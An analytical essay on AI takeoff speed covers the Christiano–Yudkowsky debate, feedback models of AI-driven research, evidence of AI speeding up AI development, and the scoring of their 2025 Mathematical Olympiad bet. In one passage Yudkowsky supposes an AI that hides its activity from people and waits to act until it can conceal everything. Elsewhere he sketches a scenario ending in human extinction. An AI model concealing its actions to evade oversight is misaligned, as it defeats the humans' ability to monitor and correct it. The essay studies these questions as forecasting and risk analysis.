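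Even a "slow" takeoff involves fast growth. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas doubling takes 23 years at 3% a year. Christiano expects a gap of years, rather than months or decades, between AI that produces growth of perhaps 50% a year and AI that produces 100%.

His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. The worse AI will already be valuable enough to transform the economy, and he expects investors to notice. If a group could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that would transform the world without taking it over.

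Christiano concludes that a slower takeoff means faster progress earlier on. This is true for a given date of superintelligence, because on his view weaker systems will already have changed the world by then. Yudkowsky objects that the date is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come at a later date.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what the doubling test requires if AI can substitute perfectly for human workers. Take human output as constant at 1 and let AI output multiply by $g$ every year. The first one-year doubling of the total then begins when AI output reaches

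$$A = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.0 | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 0.33 | 1.3 times |

Takeoff is slow in the top row and fast in the bottom two. Tripling each year is the borderline case, and a little growth in human output would make that takeoff slow. AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in every row, so a takeoff can be fast by Christiano's definition without any discontinuity.

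*AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at roughly $20 billion, growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Revenue isn't the same as output, and every earlier technology sector eventually stopped growing so fast. But if AI output kept growing at that pace until it rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast without any break from the trend.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

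In his 2021 response to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has weaker precursors, but doubts that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but they did not build one that flew 80% slower. An AI's strategy can also create a threshold, since an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

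Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, yet the abilities that helped early humans chip handaxes and outwit each other were general enough for building nuclear power plants. He infers that a small change in a mind's design can sometimes greatly widen what the mind can do.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, so that ability could change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, which should therefore improve more smoothly. AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to groups and language. Yudkowsky answers that what evolution selected for doesn't matter, because the example shows that such a step exists. It does, but it gives little idea of how often developers who try many designs and profit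 from partial successes would miss the intermediate designs.

Yudkowsky's second argument is about feedback. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001.

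The more rounds of feedback there are, the more abrupt this threshold is. After 100 rounds, a reaction that started with 1,000 neutrons would have about 905 in the first case and 1,105 in the second. After 10,000 rounds, it would have none in the first case and about 22 million in the second. Most neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but developing a new AI model takes months. The analogy therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if AI systems can improve themselves in much shorter cycles.

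Yudkowsky doesn't expect much warning from the economy. He thinks laws and slow-moving institutions will keep weaker AI from having large effects, so world output may stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them. In his central scenario, everyone dies before economic growth reaches 50% a year.

### Feedback without a break

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI research by AI systems to make AI progress very fast, without an initial jump. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It then estimates how long human researchers would take to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and how much AI would speed them up.

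| Milestone | Speed-up of software research at this point | Time to the next milestone for humans alone | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

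Four years of work at the human pace takes about ten months at 5 times that pace and about two months at 25 times. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the speed-up grows between the first superhuman coder and the first superhuman researcher, and there is a 15% chance that the two are the same system. The simulation gave a median of about four months for this step. With the growing speed-up, more than a century of human work fits into 13 months, although the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

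A superhuman coder would speed up research only fivefold because coding is one part of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such a system would write code about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to try next.

The group's later model, published in December 2025, gives more weight to that second bottleneck. It tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The fastest takeoffs happen when AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, the acceleration can fade until developers get more computing power. After adjusting the model's output, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance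 of doing so in under three.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* reaches a similar view with a different argument. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to when it could automate all of them. It argues that this could take less than a year even without a sudden change in the rate of progress, because that rate could be high enough.

A model this detailed can produce very different forecasts depending on its settings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with eight in METR's own. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and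 that the others are intuitive guesses. Stating the guesses makes them easier to criticise, but a result that matches the model's median is weak support for the model if other plausible settings would have fitted that result equally well.

### AI Impacts and the low base rate

AI Impacts hasn't seen a convincing argument that a large jump is more likely near human-level AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are rare. Its case consists mostly of replies to particular arguments for a jump.

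One argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things before, usually without large jumps. Another argument is that once a human-level AI exists, its developer can run huge numbers of copies. But audio player software can also be copied in huge numbers, and releasing a better player doesn't cause a jump because most computers already have one that is almost as good. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts doubts that it can cause one.

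The reply to threshold arguments is that passing a threshold may not cause a jump in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, and the best gun managed 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much per gun to pass the threshold. The first gun to pass it would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed might jump while value for money barely changed. This works only if people can see the payoff in advance and reach it by spending more. Yudkowsky's point about human evolution is that the payoff from general ability may not be visible in advance.

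AI Impacts also says that a substantial jump in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had been trying to improve, would make it expect more such jumps. The possible jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2024 amounted to four or five months of progress, much less than anything AI Impacts counts as large.

### Matching theories to observations

In the table below, an observation is "expected" if a theory makes it clearly more probable than it would be for someone with no view about takeoff, and "unexpected" if the theory makes it clearly less probable. These labels apply to frontier scores recorded before AI can do AI research on its own.

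| Observation | Christiano | Yudkowsky | AI Futures Project | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts beaten on an unbroken trend | Expected | Neutral | Neutral | Expected |
| One-off jump | Unexpected | Expected | Neutral | Unexpected |
| Lasting slope change | Neutral | Neutral | Expected | Neutral |
| No change: trend continues, forecasts met | Expected | Neutral | Neutral | Expected |

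The top and bottom rows have the same curve but different forecasters. Their marks are the same because none of the four theories is about forecasters.

Christiano thinks big jumps become rarer as a technology grows from a few people's invention into an industry, so a jump on a measure that many companies compete on would be stronger evidence against his view than a jump on a neglected task. For example, he attributes part of the sudden progress in the board game Go to how little effort had gone into Go programs before Google's AlphaGo.

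Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 as examples of what he expects. The table marks a jump as expected on his view but a year without one as neutral. This difference is fair because jumps are rarer than years without them. If his theory raises the chance of a jump in a given year from 5% to 15%, a jump becomes three times as probable, but the chance of a year without one falls only from 95% to 85%.

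A slope change is marked "expected" for the AI Futures Project because, in its model, AI can speed up research well before automating it. An unbroken trend is marked "neutral" for now because slower growth in computing power could cancel out that speedup. That mark would change to "unexpected" if AI were doing most of the research and progress still hadn't sped up.

A slope change is harder to count for or against Christiano's view. A sudden doubling of the pace isn't the gradual acceleration he predicts, but weaker systems would still come before stronger ones, as he expects. AI Impacts' claim is about jumps, and many of the technologies it studied changed pace, so a slope change alone wouldn't count against it. But AI Impacts also doubts that feedback among AI systems will go very fast or very far, and an extreme slope change would count against that.

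The columns for Christiano and AI Impacts are identical, so we can't use benchmark scores to distinguish between them. They differ in Christiano's prediction that world output will accelerate first.

### What benchmark scores leave untested

Faster-than-forecast progress mainly affects beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expected a given score in 2028 and sees it in 2026 has reason to bring her later forecasts forward, whatever shape of curve she expects. This can indirectly affect Christiano's prediction, which requires the economy to complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling starts. If the one-year doubling starts in January 2032, the four-year doubling has to start by January 2028, with growth averaging 19% a year over the four years. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time there is for the four-year doubling, even if AI progress stays on trend.

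A smooth record is weak evidence against a threshold that AI hasn't reached. If the threshold is the point at which AI can run AI research alone, Yudkowsky and Christiano could both predict the same smooth scores until AI reaches it. The record does test Yudkowsky's further suggestion that capabilities tend to come in lumps. Using the 85% and 95% from above, each year without a jump multiplies the odds of that suggestion being true by about 0.89. Five such years would lower its probability from 50% to 36%, assuming the years are independent.

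Likewise, a jump in test scores that has little effect on world output doesn't refute a claim about world output. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows, which depends much more on bottlenecks and on people's decisions to use it. Christiano and Yudkowsky can both explain why AI has had little effect on the world economy so far. Christiano's explanation would fail if AI could do most human work and output still hadn't accelerated.

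### Two causes of a steeper slope

Readers disagree about how to interpret a change in slope because a one-time improvement can produce one as easily as a feedback loop can. For example, the reasoning models of 2024 used new training methods, and a better method can speed up progress without giving AI a larger role in research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) studies when such feedback amplifies itself. The answer depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further progress. A simple growth equation shows how this can mislead an observer. Let $A$ be capability on a scale where progress means doublings:

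$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = b\,A^{\,f-d}$$

Here $b$ is how productive research is at the start, $f$ is the strength of the feedback, and $d$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If $f$ is larger than $d$, each doubling takes less time than the last. Raising $b$ makes every doubling faster but doesn't affect whether the doublings get shorter.

The next table compares two invented cases. In one, feedback slightly outweighs difficulty ($f-d=0.2$). In the other, difficulty slightly outweighs feedback ($f-d=-0.1$), but a new training method has halved the time needed for the first doubling.

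| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-amplifying feedback | 12.0 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| One-time gain from a new method | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

For the first two years, the one-time gain looks like the start of an explosion, while the self-amplifying case looks unremarkable. The self-amplifying case overtakes it after a little over five years, when both have doubled about eight times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise concludes that self-amplification can begin before anybody sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

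Changes in the slope of progress over time are more informative than its steepness. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to a straight line from late 2024 to mid-2026, which fits a one-time gain better than strong feedback. But if feedback were only slightly stronger than difficulty, progress would also have looked nearly straight over those 18 months.

Looking at one company can also be misleading, because companies that share or copy each other's improvements can make the industry amplify its own progress even though no single company does. Self-amplification can end after it has begun if further progress gets harder.

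### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Direct evidence about feedback would be more useful than inferences from the shape of a curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models feedback with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

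If a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5), and each extra 1% of research output improves AI by 0.8%, the product of the two elasticities is 0.4. The original 10% gain then leads to further gains of 4%, 1.6%, and so on, for a total of almost 17%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that current loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Weak loops can still have a large effect. In the simple picture above, a loop with product $k$ eventually multiplies outside improvements by $1/(1-k)$, so a product of 0.5 would double the pace of progress but not increase it further.

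METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI's help with research. This speedup could be the early part of an explosion, or the full effect of a loop with a product of about 0.5. If the product rose to 0.75, progress would be four times as fast as it was originally, but still not self-sustaining. A loop that strengthened gradually would therefore give some warning before its product reached 1, provided each round was short enough for the effects to appear in time.

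Anthropic reported in September 2026 finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's November estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its central figure for the whole speed-up was slightly below two, and METR attributed most, but not all, of that to AI. But the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a larger contribution from AI.

Companies' evidence about their own research has been hard to assess. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating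 all of it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test 15 months later. Reproducing results is a prerequisite for original research, but Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

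Naam's objection that tests favour well-defined tasks also applies here. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar by separating narrow from broad capabilities, since AI might get better at optimising research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work. Scores would then rise with little change in world output. The feedback would also be weaker if the benchmarks left out the hard parts of research.

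Todd concluded earlier in 2026 that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Researchers can write code much faster and still wait just as long for computing power, as in the AI Futures Project's calculation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

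### Redrawn trends and missing predictions

Critics of gradualism say that its defenders can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Yudkowsky's version of this objection, which is that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot, even if it didn't at the time. Yudkowsky adds that almost any event has some precursor, but that people couldn't necessarily have used it to predict the event.

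The choice of break date has the same problem. Forecasting AI Futures reports that, around Mythos Preview, the pace of progress on Anthropic's own index a little less than doubles if the break is set at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break is set one model later, the pace more than quadruples, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. An analyst can therefore get either a moderate change in slope or something close to a jump by choosing the break date.

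Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this when they argued about Go in 2021. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, on a rating scale based on game results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years' worth of progress in roughly five, which put it 11 years ahead of trend. Christiano first estimated the lead at about five or six years, then settled on about ten after redoing the calculation and allowing for the extra computing power. Critics complain about this kind of flexibility, although in this case each revision made the jump larger and so weakened his own argument.

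Christiano's best defence was that the trend came from a chart made in 2014, before AlphaGo existed. A gradualist who names the measure and the trend beforehand can't change them afterwards. He also pointed out that he and others had looked at every historical case they could find, and almost none resembled what Yudkowsky imagined.

The corresponding complaint about threshold theories is that they predict too little about the years before the threshold. Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that would distinguish their views before it was too late to matter. He objected to being told that AlphaGo should have surprised him, since Yudkowsky hadn't made an easily identifiable prediction about it either.

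Yudkowsky thought this was like asking someone who predicts that humans will warm the planet what effect *Homo erectus* should have had on the climate. A theory can be right about what happens above a threshold without predicting anything about the approach to it. That is a fair defense against the charge that the theory is wrong, but it also means that surprises before the threshold can't count as evidence for the theory.

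His view does make one economic prediction, that world output won't double within any four-year period before powerful AI arrives. But this can't count in his favour until such AI arrives, and on his view people may not survive to check it. The two looked for a question that would resolve sooner and found one in AI's chances at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

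## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky first proposed several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect those any time soon either. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where their forecasts differed by a factor of two.

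Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Developers had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to work within the contest's time limits. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that.

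Neither man expected an AI to win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%, which was close to the 8.6% that domain experts gave in the Persuasion Tournament later that year.

Christiano at first thought an AI could not win gold by 2025. He changed his mind within a week, without any news about AI, after looking up old problems and finding that four full solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold. In comments on a prediction market about the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later called his first view a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He thought that this bias and a wish to stay consistent had lowered his final estimate.

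### Scoring in bits

Christiano scored the bet in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. He took Yudkowsky's number as exactly 16%. Gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit, and four contests without gold would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13$$

The prizes are uneven because the outcomes weren't equally likely. Based on his own probability estimate of 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits based on his own estimate of 16%.

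On this scoring, an observer who had trusted both men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much without one. Christiano originally put these weights in the main text of his post, but a commenter called them far too strong and suggested factors closer to 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano then moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Someone pointed out in a reply that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right.

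### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, which forecasters rarely do. He qualified both figures he gave with "perhaps" or "maybe."

| Claim | Before | After a gold | Odds before | Odds after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.0 |
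| Takeoff is hard | 30% | 50% | 3 to 7 | 1 to 1 | 2.3 |

The numbers also imply how likely he thought gold was in each kind of world. Write $G$ for a gold and $H$ for a hard takeoff, and use 8% as his overall probability of gold:

$$P(G\mid H)=\frac{0.5\times0.08}{0.3}\approx 13\% \qquad P(G\mid \text{not } H)=\frac{0.5\times0.08}{0.7}\approx 6\%$$

He therefore thought gold unlikely under either kind of takeoff, so a gold would change his estimate by only 20 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, four contests without gold should have lowered that estimate from 30% to about 28%.

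He would make the takeoff update because a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts set the pace of AI, rather than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". He didn't spell out the connection, but he probably thought that if progress depends on somebody deciding to make a serious attempt, a neglected ability can go from poor to excellent in the time one project takes. On this reasoning, an ability that depended mostly on computing power would arrive when the computing power did, and weaker versions would come first.

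Christiano also thought the bet would provide little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend in AI's Olympiad results to extrapolate, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in automated theorem proving had been low. He didn't think it would reveal much about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether investors would put a lot of money into economically important AI before a takeoff.

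So a gold medal would make Christiano think a hard takeoff more likely, even though it would not show whether any trend in AI progress had been discontinuous. His inference from the medal to a hard takeoff depends entirely on the claim about effort.

### The results of July 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems came close to a gold medal, solving four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. But experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Christiano had said beforehand that he wouldn't make any of his updates for a silver.

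In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, with full solutions to problems 1 to 5 and none to problem 6.

In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that IMO coordinators graded the model's answers by the same criteria as the students', and that the model worked in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. They add that the IMO checked the answers but not the system that produced them, so the public has only Google's account of how the model worked.

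OpenAI didn't enter officially, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei says that the company hired former IMO medallists as graders. Three of them marked each proof, and all agreed it was correct.

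OpenAI's self-grading is a weakness because one lost point would have meant no medal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that messy, non-standard proofs are harder to mark because the coordinators have to work out whether they are valid and agree on how many points to deduct for each gap. OpenAI's proofs were in an odd, clipped style. But the bet didn't depend on them, since official graders gave Google's answers full marks on the same five problems.

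### Settling the bet

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his judging rules on Manifold. Only complete solutions counted, and the system could submit one final proof per problem. Developers couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best run. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Yudkowsky had once spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, so a trader on Manifold argued that a new model's score on the 2024 problems should count. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He would have put the probability at about 10%, rather than 8%, if the bet had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The July results met the stricter terms, without that extension.

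The market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, it resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky gets the one bit.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen. His rule was to count problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it was the hardest problem under his rule. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that no language model found the right final answer, let alone a proof. OpenAI used a lot of computation on the problem, and its model eventually returned "no answer". AlphaProof had proved problem 6 in 2024, but this didn't count because it took days and the forecast required solving the problem within the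 contest's time limit. Christiano was right but earns no bits, because Yudkowsky had made no competing forecast.

### How large an update the gold deserved

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a July 2025 roundup of reactions, calls the outcome of the bet not entirely clear-cut because no AI solved problem 6. The bet was about gold, so its outcome seems clear enough, but the unsolved problem matters more for how far Christiano would update. He had written that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be in the same direction but "somewhat more limited". His 50% probability of a hard takeoff therefore applied to a stronger result than the one that occurred, and he gave no figure for this one. If the likelihood ratio were 1.5 instead of 2.3, his probability would rise from 30% to 39%.

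The update should also be smaller because the problem set was easy. Epoch AI uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 50 means "brutal". Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and problem 6 was rated 50. An easy set makes gold more likely under every hypothesis, so it moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Epoch AI concludes that AI systems could already solve problems at this level and that the main advance was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

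Most of the surprise had also arrived earlier. The roundup quotes the median forecast for the year of an AI gold at four dates.

| Date of forecast | Median year for an AI gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The forecast from July 2021 was 18 years too late, but by July 2022 the error had shrunk to 4 years. Just before the 2025 announcements, the Manifold market put the chance of gold at around 40%, according to a comment in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If the news since 2022 affected the probability of hard takeoff only by changing the chance of gold, then on Christiano's numbers, someone who gave gold a 40% chance should already have given hard takeoff about 37%. The medal would then add 13 points rather than 20. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics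 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### Whether engineering effort set the pace

Much of OpenAI's account fits Christiano's claim about effort. The core team had three people, who made a final push of about two months on ideas that had started to come together perhaps six months earlier. When Wei joined OpenAI, he thought a gold in 2025 was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, his teammate Noam Brown was willing to bet on gold. A colleague told Brown there was "really no chance" and that two-to-one odds against would be attractive, but didn't want to bet against the team. Brown later said the result relied on recently developed techniques and had surprised many researchers at OpenAI.

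Those colleagues presumably knew more than outsiders about the company's computing plans. If scaling alone had determined when AI would win gold, they should have been able to predict it. One commenter on LessWrong similarly concluded that once a goal is within reach of current methods, the time to get there depends more on "prioritization and developer skill". Google also made a deliberate effort, training its model with new reinforcement learning techniques and giving it a curated set of solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems.

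But the same interview also supports the opposite answer. Wei's team relied on OpenAI's existing work on training and running large models, and avoided anything built specifically for the Olympiad. Part of the gain came from more computation, since the model could work on a problem for around 100 minutes, compared with about a tenth of a minute for models a year earlier. Public models weren't far behind. Epoch AI notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others when testers let it make many attempts and pick the best. Another LessWrong commenter would have expected this performance from OpenAI simply applying more reinforcement learning to bigger models.

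Wei also described a regular progression in how long top human solvers need for the problems AI can do: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school problems, 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 for a US qualifying contest and 100 for the IMO. He published this progression with the result, so although it looks steady, nobody had committed to the trend beforehand.

Christiano had expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional automated theorem prover, in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. That would have been a clear case of work on one task producing an ability sooner. Instead, general language models won gold in a year that required 35 points. Specialised systems also did well. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance's system solved four.

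The contest takes place only once a year, so several groups succeeding in the same month is weaker evidence than it seems that a general improvement in models explains all their results. A company that could have won gold in October 2024 and another that became able to only in June 2025 would both have announced it in July 2025.

There is also little evidence about how the systems reached gold. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus complains that neither company has given substantial information about how it designed and trained its system. It would be useful to apply OpenAI's new technique to an older model and to run the newer model without it, but only OpenAI could do that.

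Based on public information, effort probably brought the date forward by some months, when general models were already close. That supports Christiano's claim, but with a likelihood ratio below 2.3. Little effort had gone into this field before, so a small team could make a large difference. A hard takeoff would need the same thing to happen in AI research itself, where companies already spend heavily and many people are looking for the same improvements.
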